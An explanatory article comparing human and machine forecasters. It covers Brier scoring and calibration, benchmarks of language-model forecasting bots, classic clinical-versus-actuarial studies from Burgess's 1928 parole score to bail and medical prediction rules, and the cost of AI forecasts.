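# Why automated prediction can beat human forecasters, and where it does not

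## What does it mean for a machine to forecast better than a person?

A forecast is a claim about something nobody can check yet, such as whether a patient will relapse, how much rain will fall on Thursday, whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole, or who will win an election. Most people who forecast for a living rely on experience and judgement. Researchers have compared their forecasts with those of fixed procedures since the 1920s, and with those of language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, since 2022. Whether the machine does better depends on the kind of machine, how the forecasts are scored, which people it is compared with, and what information each had at the time.

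### Kinds of forecast

A judgmental forecast is one that a person makes by weighing the evidence in their head, with or without the help of models. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) contrast it with statistical forecasting, in which people build and tune a model but don't adjust its individual outputs. So an economist who runs a model and then uses their own judgment to adjust the result by half a point has made a judgmental forecast.

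The simplest machine forecast uses a fixed formula. A parole office might add a point for each earlier conviction, subtract one for a steady job, and look up how often past prisoners with the same total reoffended (their base rate). A clerk can do this by hand. In a statistical model, an algorithm chooses the weight each factor gets. It finds the weights that best fit the known outcomes in thousands of old files, then applies them to the new file. Zou and colleagues note that this works well when there are many past observations and the world has not changed much since. Both methods count as mechanical prediction because they always put the same inputs through the same steps.

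An AI forecaster is harder to classify. It is a language model, usually with search and other software around it, that reads about a question and states a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which software agents search the news and produce several forecasts of the same event, a supervising agent reconciles them, and a statistical correction adjusts the final number. Such a system does a judgmental forecaster's job, answering one-off questions for which no table of past cases exists. Two runs on the same question may find different articles and produce different probabilities. The century of evidence about formulas therefore does not necessarily apply to AI forecasters, nor is their success evidence about formulas such as parole tables.

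### Keeping score

One outcome cannot settle whether a probability was any good. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, that was supposed to happen three times in ten. Scoring therefore needs many questions, and the usual yardstick is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all questions. Lower is better. (Brier's own version gives figures twice as large, so scores from different studies need a second look.)

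| Question | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow? | Yes (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Interest rate cut this month? | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Mayor re-elected? | No (0) | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | | 0.163 | | 0.272 |

The bold forecaster came closer on two of the three questions but still lost, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss heavily. According to the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the bold forecaster would have done better on these three questions by answering 50% each time.

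A little algebra separates skill from luck. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q. With probability p the event happens and costs the forecaster (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and costs q². Weight the two costs by their probabilities, multiply out, and the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term measures the uncertainty of the event itself. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and no forecaster, human or machine, can expect to score below it. The second term measures the forecaster's error, as the squared difference between the stated probability q and the true probability p. It is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

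Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because the best achievable average score depends on the true chances of the events. A score of 0.22 is close to the best possible where those chances are around 30%, since the minimum is 0.21, but very poor where they are around 5% and the minimum is just under 0.05. Small gaps between scores can also hide real differences in skill, because being off by ten percentage points on every question adds only 0.01 to a forecaster's average score.

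The penalty for a wrong probability is tiny when the event is rare. If the true chance is one in a thousand and the forecaster says one in a hundred, the tenfold error adds only 0.00008 to the expected score, but an insurer who used that forecast to price flood cover would charge about ten times too much. Zou and colleagues cite a warning from the essayist Nassim Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock that nobody has worked out how to run a forecasting tournament for probabilities below 1%.

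Nobody observes p for a single event, so in practice analysts sort forecasts into groups. Take 100 days, 30 of them rainy, and three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Says | Rain follows on | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac | 30% every day | 30 of 100 days | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Careful | 10% on 50 days, 50% on the other 50 | 5 of 50, 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
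| Overconfident | 0% on the first 50, 80% on the other 50 | 5 of 50, 25 of 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the events a forecaster puts at 20% should happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The Brier score equals the uncertainty in the weather itself (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for an event that happens 30% of the time), plus the calibration error, minus the resolution.

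The almanac is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. This is one reason *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that calibration on its own can penalise useful forecasting. The overconfident forecaster sorts the days exactly as well as the careful one but scores worse than the almanac. Recalibrating its forecasts with a formula fitted to past results, which turned every 0% into 10% and every 80% into 50%, would close that gap completely. Recalibration can't help the almanac in the same way because its forecasts don't distinguish one day from another.

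ForecastBench, a running contest between language models and people that the Forecasting Research Institute maintains, publishes its results on a friendlier scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, one with perfect foresight scores 100, and one who is always certain of the wrong answer scores 0. The cautious forecaster above scores about 60 and the bold one about 48. The index is not a percentage of correct answers, since a forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side every time but scores only 51. The square root also means the index is not strictly proper, a flaw that readers pointed out and Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in March 2026. Over hundreds of questions the distortion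 is tiny, and because ForecastBench takes the root after averaging, the ranking stays the same.

### Better than which person?

The weakest human opponent is an ordinary member of the public. An expert in the field comes next, but experts' advantage can be smaller than their credentials suggest. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls Tetlock's 2005 book on political and economic predictions, in which the specialists barely beat random guessing. The next opponent is a single top forecaster. This may be a superforecaster, Tetlock's word for someone with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, or a Pro forecaster, someone with a top record whom the question platform Metaculus hires as a human benchmark. Then comes the median forecast of a team or crowd, and last the price on a prediction market. If a contract that pays a dollar when the event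 happens trades at 36 cents, the price implies a 36% chance.

Crowds rank above individuals partly because of arithmetic. Suppose one forecaster says 40%, another says 80%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.36 and 0.04 (lower is better), which average 0.20, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The gain is also 0.04 if the event doesn't happen. Whenever forecasters disagree, their average forecast scores better than they do on average, and the gain grows with the disagreement. The ranking at the top is less certain. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's data, found that superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.083 on 57 questions where the market price scored 0.100, but the lead is not statistically significant after correction for the 527 forecasters in the analysis.

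Whether a machine forecasts better than people can depend on whether it is compared with individuals, crowds or market prices. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls its bot superhuman because it did better than experienced individuals, though it was only roughly level with crowds. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten bots finished almost even with a team of ten Pros in that summer's round of Metaculus's contest, but four of the Pros individually beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026, and a month later Dominus found that no entrant demonstrably beat the market price it had seen. Both findings can be true because the first compares models with superforecasters and the second compares them with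 market prices.

People disagree about whether a group of superforecasters is too strong or too weak an opponent for a model. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought it unfair to compare a single model with the group's median. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that the group was too weak, because the superforecasters worked alone and under time pressure, with about eight to a question, whereas a basic Good Judgment commission gets sixteen or more. Good Judgment sells those commissions, but its point about teams still holds. The commenter is asking whether a model can replace one forecaster, while the company is asking whether it can replace a firm of them.

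### What makes a comparison fair

People and machines should answer the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Harford notes that it is much easier to predict whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. ForecastBench does not meet this standard. Its superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the machines now answer different ones. ForecastBench uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty to compare their results, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes.

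The machine and the person should also forecast on the same date. A machine that answers on Friday can use news that was not available to an expert who answered on Monday. Zou and colleagues found that both human crowds and models became more accurate as the resolution date approached.

Comparing forecasters on "the same information" can mean giving both sides an identical file, which tests who weighs evidence better, or letting each side find what it can, which tests who forecasts better overall. Other people's forecasts complicate both designs. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated with that price at 0.994 and matched it exactly on 26 of 122 questions, according to figures from the benchmark's own team that Good Judgment quotes. The superforecasters saw prices too, so the model had no advantage there, but answers so close to the price reveal little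 about its own forecasting ability. Paleka and colleagues add that a model can pick up human forecasts from its training data, in which case the claim that it "matches human performance" is circular.

A fair comparison also requires that any adjustment made to the machine's forecasts be made to the human ones. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier analyses, describes a model that beat the human crowd only after its forecasts were recalibrated, but nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts.

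Finally, nobody should know the outcomes when forecasts are made. The surest way to achieve this is to ask about future events, but waiting for the outcomes can take months or years. To avoid the wait, researchers run backtests, which use questions with known answers and a forecaster whose information supposedly stops at an earlier date. It is hard to prevent leakage, in which later information reaches the forecaster and inflates its score. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes leakage through the inputs from leakage through the model's weights, which cleaning the inputs cannot remove.

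Paleka and colleagues collect examples of how answers can leak into tests that use past events. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the riot of January 2021. One version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. When a prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model produced the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, though this may have been a guess. The choice of questions can also give answers away. A question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100 can be graded in 2025 only if the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had a flaw of this kind, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason.

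As a partial remedy, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes breaking a model's written reasoning into single claims and dating each one. ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about events that have not happened yet. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, explains that newer models had already learned the answers to older fixed sets of questions.

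A live test can still mislead if it has few questions or if their outcomes are correlated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who sees the next American presidential election as a toss-up, but picks a winner anyway and answers every question about 2025 politics as if that candidate will win. Half the time this forecaster will score very badly, and half the time they will rank first, above everyone who reported their uncertainty honestly. A contest with hundreds of entrants will probably include one or two who gambled this way and guessed right.

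### Five claims for the machine

The usual case for machine forecasts makes five claims.

1. Cost: once the system exists, one more forecast costs little, while an expert's hours are scarce and expensive.
2. Data: a machine can use more past cases and read more documents than any person.
3. Speed: it answers sooner, and can answer again whenever the news changes.
4. Small probabilities: people give unlikely events more weight than their chances warrant, and a machine need not.
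5. Self-interest: a pundit, an analyst or a minister may gain from a particular answer, and a formula has no career to protect.

A machine that is slightly less accurate than a person could still be worth using because it is cheaper and faster. The claims about data, small probabilities and self-interest are reasons to expect the machine to be more accurate, so they have to be tested with scores like the ones above. For small probabilities, however, the Brier score is least informative.

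Parts of this argument were made before any AI forecaster worked. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) suggested that machine learning systems might combine more information than people, work faster and be nonpartisan. A year later, Zou and colleagues made an early version of the argument for language models in the paper that introduced Autocast, a collection of past tournament questions with dated news articles. They wrote that human forecasting expertise is scarce, and that models read faster and can find patterns in noisy data that people miss. Their best model got 65% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 92% for the human crowd and 50% for random guessing.

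## Do formulas beat experts who have the same information?

Researchers test whether experts or formulas weigh evidence better by giving both the same information and comparing their forecasts. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the psychologists Grove and Meehl trace these comparisons to a 1928 report on parole in Illinois.

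### Burgess's parole score

Illinois prison officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours, and the governor appointed a commission to examine the system. One of its members, the sociologist Ernest Burgess, used the records of 3,000 paroled men to sort them by 21 factors, such as type of offence, age and work record. He gave each man one point for every factor that put him in a category with a below-average rate of parole violations, then added up the points. Some of the factors were far from neutral. Stevenson and Cox (2026) report in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that he considered race or nationality, and a "social type" such as hobo or ne'er-do-well.

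Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints Burgess's results for 1,000 of the men. With four of the middle rows merged, they look like this:

| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 10–13 | 395 | 20.0% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Two prison psychiatrists (three, according to Grove and Meehl) had also judged prisoners as likely to succeed on parole, likely to fail, or doubtful. Comparing a score with these verdicts requires a cut-off, and accounts of the study differ because they use different cut-offs. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 figures, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, match a cut-off of seven points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) uses ten.

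| Forecaster | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Score, success = 10 points or more | 86% | 51% |
| Score, success = 7 points or more | 76% | 69% |

With the cut-off at ten, the score did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both predicted successes and predicted failures. With the cut-off at seven, it did somewhat worse on predicted successes and much better on predicted failures. The psychiatrists also had the easier task, because they could set hard cases aside as doubtful.

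The score beat the psychiatrists but was still not very accurate. Only 28.5% of the men violated parole, so predicting success for all of them would have been right 71.5% of the time. The score was right 72.2% of the time with the cut-off at ten and 75.7% with the cut-off at seven. It was more useful as a source of probabilities. Giving each man the violation rate for his row of the full table produces a Brier score of 0.158 (lower is better), against 0.204 for giving everyone 28.5%. Even this improvement is overstated, because Burgess used the same men's outcomes to award the points. Schuessler cites a check of 22 published parole tables, which on average made only 16% fewer errors than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

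### Meehl's question and two large reviews

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, turned scattered comparisons like this into the general question of whether an expert or a formula predicts better when both have the same facts about a person and only a few outcomes are possible. Meehl separated the kind of data from the method of combining them. A therapist's impression that a patient is hostile can go into a formula as a rating from one to five, so the question is whether a person or a formula should turn the observations into a forecast, not whether human observation is useful.

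Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later concluded that the exception contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Meehl was cautious in 1954 because almost all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and they often included little information about how skilled the clinicians were.

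One of those studies, by Theodore Sarbin, tested forecasts of grades for 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude test score into an equation that Sarbin had fitted to data from an earlier class. The university's counsellors had both numbers, plus further test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. For men, the counsellors' forecasts had a correlation of 0.35 with the actual grades, and the equation's had 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. For women, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.70. Meehl thought these differences too small to count as a win for the equation, but the counsellors' extra information had given them no measurable advantage.

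By the 1990s there were enough studies for a formal meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Grove, Zald and colleagues published theirs in 2000 as *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*. They searched for English-language studies since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health-related matters, including diagnoses. Each study had to report the accuracy of at least one human forecast and one mechanical forecast for the same people. They left out comparisons in which the clinicians could skip hard cases but the formula could not. In every study they included, the clinicians had at least the information the formula had. Studies that gave the formula extra information would also have qualified, but there were none.

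They found 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons. To stop a study with dozens of comparisons from dominating, they took the median difference within each one. They called a result clear only if the gap was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. On that standard, 63 studies clearly favoured the mechanical method, 65 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 clearly favoured the clinician. (Grove and Meehl's preliminary count had been 64, 64 and 8.)

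In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula, which makes their losses harder to excuse. The eight studies in which clinicians outperformed the formula had no obvious feature in common, such as a field or a type of expert. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and the clinicians' extra information. Neither training nor experience made much difference to how well clinicians did against the formula.

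Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview. Many practitioners would expect the opposite, since a conversation seems to reveal what a form leaves out. Perhaps people give too much weight to vivid details from interviews, though the researchers could not test that explanation in their meta-analysis.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. Recht reports that among the 48 comparisons that met the review's strictest standards, the statistical method did better in 52%, the two performed similarly in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%. Palo Alto University gives the average advantage of the statistical method as 13%, rising to 17% for violent or criminal behaviour. A 13% gain is modest, about the same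 as going from 47 correct predictions in a hundred to 53.

### Why a formula can beat the person it copies

A formula has two possible advantages over an expert. Its weights can come from recorded outcomes, whereas many experts never learn how their cases turned out. It also always gives the same answer for the same file. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg isolated the second advantage by building formulas that imitated experts' judgments, without using outcome data.

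Goldberg used data from 29 clinicians who had judged, from personality-test profiles, whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of test scores that matched that clinician's judgements as closely as possible. Although each model was fitted only to the clinician's judgements, most of the models agreed with the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinicians they were based on. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the clinicians.

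A clinician's judgement has two parts, the part that the weighted sum reproduces and a remainder. The remainder may contain real insight, such as a telling combination of scores, or it may contain fatigue, mood and the influence of the previous patient. If it has no connection with the outcome, then

judge's accuracy = model's accuracy × agreement between judge and model

where all three are correlations. So if a model correlates 0.40 with the outcome and 0.80 with the judge it imitates, the judge will correlate only 0.32 with the outcome. The judge would do better than this if the remainder contained insight, and could even beat the model. In Goldberg's data, whatever insight the clinicians had was usually not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

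In the language of statistics, the random part of the remainder is noise, while bias is an error that leans the same way on average. Suppose a psychiatrist sees five files on different days, identical in every respect that matters, and each prisoner's true chance of violating parole is 30%. She puts the chances at 20%, 35%, 35%, 50% and 60%. Her average is 40%, so her bias is ten percentage points. Her mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

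mean squared error = bias² + noise (the variance of her answers)

0.029 = 0.010 + 0.019

A formula that gives 40% every time has all of her bias, but its error is only 0.010, about a third of hers, even though it contains nothing she did not already believe. Her expected Brier score would be 0.239 and the formula's 0.220, against 0.210 for someone who knew the true chance. Removing the remaining 0.010 requires outcome data, because only the outcomes show that 40% is too high.

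### How little the weights matter

If consistency accounts for much of the gain, the exact weights should not matter much. Robyn Dawes tested this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He put every variable on a common scale and made sure each one pushed the forecast in the right direction, so that better grades, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. One kind of formula then gave all variables equal weight. Another drew the sizes of the weights at random. He reported these correlations with the outcome:

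| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The last column shows how the fitted weights performed on cases not used to fit them. They did clearly better than equal weights on Goldberg's 861 patients but worse on the two student tasks, which had only about a hundred students each. With so few cases, fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample. Equal weights avoid this problem because they are not fitted to the data.

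In the last row, the judge is a university admissions committee. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) observe in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that single items in the applicants' files predicted better than the committee, which had read the files in full.

Random weights have since beaten professional assessors too. In 2020, Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel studied three samples totaling 847 candidates for executive jobs. Experts at a consulting firm had rated each candidate on seven dimensions and then given an overall score. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings using 10,000 sets of random weights. In two samples, all 10,000 formulas predicted later job performance better than the experts' overall scores. In the third, 77% did.

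Random weights work in these tests because someone has already chosen relevant variables and knows whether each should raise or lower the prediction. In an earlier study in Meehl's book, skilled readers of social-work interviews were likewise good at noticing what mattered but couldn't combine it into a prediction. They rated several fairly complex features of each case, and a crude sum of their ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' progress in a new sample. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the interviews, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another.

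Grove and Meehl found in their meta-analysis that weighted formulas performed best and that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well, so Dawes's result does not mean that any sum will predict well. Differences in scale may partly explain this, since adding a test score out of 800 to a grade out of 4 makes the grade almost irrelevant. Dawes had put his variables on the same scale before adding them.

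### A test on real bail decisions

In many of these studies the experts' forecasts had no consequences, so the experts may not have tried as hard as they would at work. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied real decisions by judges. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past cases, using the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and applied it to cases not used in training. Their data covered about 758,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013.

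The judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of these released defendants failed to appear in court. In a simulation, following the model's ranking cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

These estimates, like Burgess's table, are based on outcomes only for people who were released. For example, a judge might see 100 defendants with identical records and release 60, of whom 9 (15%) fail to appear. The other 40 might have failed to appear more often, because the judge met all 100 and may have jailed the ones who were drunk in court or had no family with them. If 40% of those jailed would have failed to appear, the true rate for the whole group is 25%, and a model that learned from the released defendants would underestimate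 the group's risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing judges. Cases went to New York's judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released many people whom strict ones would have jailed, so those people's outcomes are known. The researchers took the defendants released by lenient judges and used the model to select additional people to jail, until the total jailed matched a stricter judge's. The model's selections would have prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges' choices did. This check uses only known outcomes, so it covers only defendants whom the lenient judges released.

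Goldberg's effect also appeared here. Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model that predicted the judges' own decisions, and releasing people according to this model gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. The judges saw the defendants in person, but whatever they reacted to in the courtroom seems to have added more noise than information.

### Is the contest rigged?

Recht, who works on machine learning, accepts the evidence but thinks the way the comparison is set up nearly guarantees the result. When people's files contain the same data, a forecaster who has only those data must give them all the same probability of reoffending. The Brier score is lowest on average when that probability equals the group's true rate of reoffending, so that rate is the best possible forecast. The details change with other scoring rules, but the best forecast still depends only on the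 rate. If the future resembles the past, the rate among earlier cases is a good estimate, and an actuarial table provides it. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once everyone agrees to judge forecasts by their average score over a few fixed outcomes, the scoring method determines which procedure is best.

Suppose 30 of 100 men with identical files reoffend. The table gives each man a 30% risk, for a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A psychiatrist using the same files predicts 10% for half the men and 50% for the other half. If her split is unrelated to who reoffends, she scores 0.25. She can beat the table only if she sorts the men by something not in the files.

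Recht's argument explains well why experts should not expect to beat the best possible table. But most of the formulas in these studies were not the best possible. Burgess gave every factor one point, and Yu and Kuncel used random weights. Recht's argument does not imply that a trained assessor must lose to random weights. Assessors lose because people combine information inconsistently, which researchers could only discover by testing them.

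Recht's argument also assumes that both sides have the same data, but most clinicians in Grove's collection had more. They could sort people by whatever the formula had missed. Meehl gave an example of when this should work. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday as usual, while a clinician knows he has just broken his leg. If such cases were common in the studies, the extra information should have visibly improved the clinicians' scores, but it rarely did.

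Formulas assume that the future will resemble the past, which is a weakness. Illinois drew up a new parole table in 1938 from earlier releases. Schuessler describes a check on 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, which found violation rates about 13 percent below the table's predictions on average. Violation rates had fallen at every risk level, and the table could not account for the change. The criminologist Lloyd Ohlin later proposed updating it every year, using each new group's first year on parole to estimate its eventual violation rate. Recht notes that some medical risk scores become unreliable within years but go decades without such updates.

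Recht objects more broadly that Meehl's question applies only where someone can list the possible outcomes in advance and put the evidence into a form a machine can read. Even there, a doctor or judge may care about benefits to the person in front of them that the score does not count. These are good reasons not to let a forecast settle a decision by itself, but they don't show that the expert's forecast is any more accurate.

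### Why doctors hold their own

The evidence least favorable to formulas comes from medicine. A clinical prediction rule is a short checklist or score that helps a doctor decide whether a patient has a particular disease. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that tested such rules and doctors on the same patients, for 13 conditions ranging from blood clots to sore throats. It concludes that the rules were rarely superior to the doctors' judgment.

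They used two measures instead of a single accuracy figure. The first was the share of patients whom the doctor or the rule judged not to have the disease, or "cleared". The second was the rate of missed diagnoses, which is the share of cleared patients who did have the disease. Of the 46 comparisons, the rule had a lower rate of missed diagnoses in 2, a similar rate in 36 and a higher rate in 8. Both of the rules that had a lower rate also raised more false alarms.

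A checklist for blood clots in the lung shows the trade-off between missing disease and testing healthy people. In a study of 8,138 emergency patients, the checklist cleared 24%, of whom 1.3% had the disease. Doctors cleared 67%, of whom 3.0% had it. The checklist was safer but sent far more healthy people for tests. Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences in their review reflect thresholds like these. Designers may set a rule to miss as few cases as possible, while doctors vary in how they weigh missed cases against unnecessary tests. Such differences can arise even when the rule and the doctors are equally good at telling the sick from the healthy.

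The conflict with Grove's meta-analysis is partly a matter of emphasis. Nearly half of Grove's studies were ties too, and a tie supports both "formulas are rarely worse" and "rules are rarely better". But the clear results also differ. In nine of the comparisons that Sanders and colleagues collected, the rule missed about as many diagnoses as the doctors and raised fewer false alarms. In at least ten, it did worse on one measure and no better on the other. That is roughly even, whereas the clear results in Grove's collection favoured the formula by 63 to 8.

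The most likely explanation is that these doctors were already working a little like formulas. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, they recorded their findings on a structured form, often one that listed the same items as the rule. In 5 more, they could see the rule's result before they decided. Only 8 comparisons tested doctors without either kind of help. Structured forms can improve diagnosis, as Sanders and colleagues point out, and they may well reduce the inconsistency that made Goldberg's clinicians less accurate. Some of the rules also relied on doctors' judgment. The Wells score for lung clots, one of the most heavily studied, adds points if the doctor thinks another diagnosis is less likely than a clot.

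The tasks differed as well. These doctors were identifying existing disease in patients they had just examined, and a scan or swab would often show soon afterwards whether they were right. A parole psychiatrist predicts behaviour years ahead and may never learn the outcome. Weak studies are a less convincing explanation. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. But one of the most common flaws was that whoever calculated the rule's score might already have known the true diagnosis, which would tend to favour the rule.

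Doctors may also behave differently when they know researchers are testing them. In two of the three ankle-injury studies, a set of rules for ordering X-rays flagged more patients than the doctors did. The doctors in one of those studies probably knew every patient would get an X-ray, so they could say "no fracture" at no risk. In a randomised trial where the decision was real, emergency doctors sent 99.6% of patients for an X-ray, compared with 79% under the same rules.

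## How much cheaper and faster is a machine forecast?

In nearly half of the studies in Grove's collection, the formula and the clinician were about equally accurate. When that happens, it makes sense to use the cheaper method, and a parole table costs almost nothing to use once someone has drawn it up. AI forecasters cost more because they have to find and read information before they answer.

### The price of one forecast

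After its autumn 2025 tournament for AI forecasting bots, Metaculus asked the developers how they had built them, and 39 replied, including 29 prize winners (grace_mclain, 2026, *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*). The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the bottom half of the winners spent about $0.50. Winners' bots made about 28 requests to language models per question, compared with 7 for the others. They usually divided these requests between research, forecasting, criticising draft forecasts and combining several forecasts into one.

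Some of those calls repeat the same forecast, because averaging several runs of a bot cancels part of the noise. A formula needs no repeats, since it gives the same output whenever the inputs are the same. If independent runs vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the noise adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score of a single run but only 0.002 to that of a five-run average.

It's unclear how much spending more improves a bot's accuracy. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, bots' scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with cost per question and 0.20 with the number of calls, and both correlations could easily be due to chance.

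Commercial services can cost more. In his July 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system built by the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes and used $8 in credits to estimate the chance at 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

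Alexander guessed that a human team would charge tens of thousands of dollars for that question and take weeks. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he estimated that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and also takes weeks. These figures are rough, but forecast buyers describe the same problem. Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs the Forecasting Initiative at the think tank RAND, said in 2025 that human forecasters would need months just to make first forecasts on all the questions RAND wants to track.

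Amateurs are much cheaper. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied volunteers who received a $150 or $250 gift certificate for forecasting at least 25 questions in a season. That is at most $10 per question for each volunteer, or $500 per question for a crowd of 50. But the volunteers were mostly donating their time, and a company with an urgent question can't count on that.

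### A thousand questions for ninety days

The table below compares the cost of following 1,000 questions for 90 days with a bot and with a human panel. It uses a price of $1.40 per forecast for the bot, and assumes the panel charges $5,000 for its first forecast on a question and $500 for each update.

| Job | Forecasts | Bot | Human panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, once | 1 | $1.40 | $5,000 |
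| One question, daily for 90 days | 90 | $126 | $49,500 |
| 1,000 questions, once | 1,000 | $1,400 | $5 million |
| 1,000 questions, daily for 90 days | 90,000 | $126,000 | $49.5 million |

The bot saves about $5,000 on a single forecast, which hardly matters if the decision is worth millions. The large savings come from covering more questions and updating the forecasts more often. But nobody would pay a panel $49.5 million. With $126,000 to spend, the organisation would buy 25 panel forecasts, never update them, and leave the other 975 questions unanswered. So people would not have made most of the bot's 90,000 forecasts.

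This is why Vassalo said a machine as good as the crowd would be enough, even if it wasn't as good as a superforecaster. It could monitor hundreds of questions and pick out the few that deserved his best people's attention.

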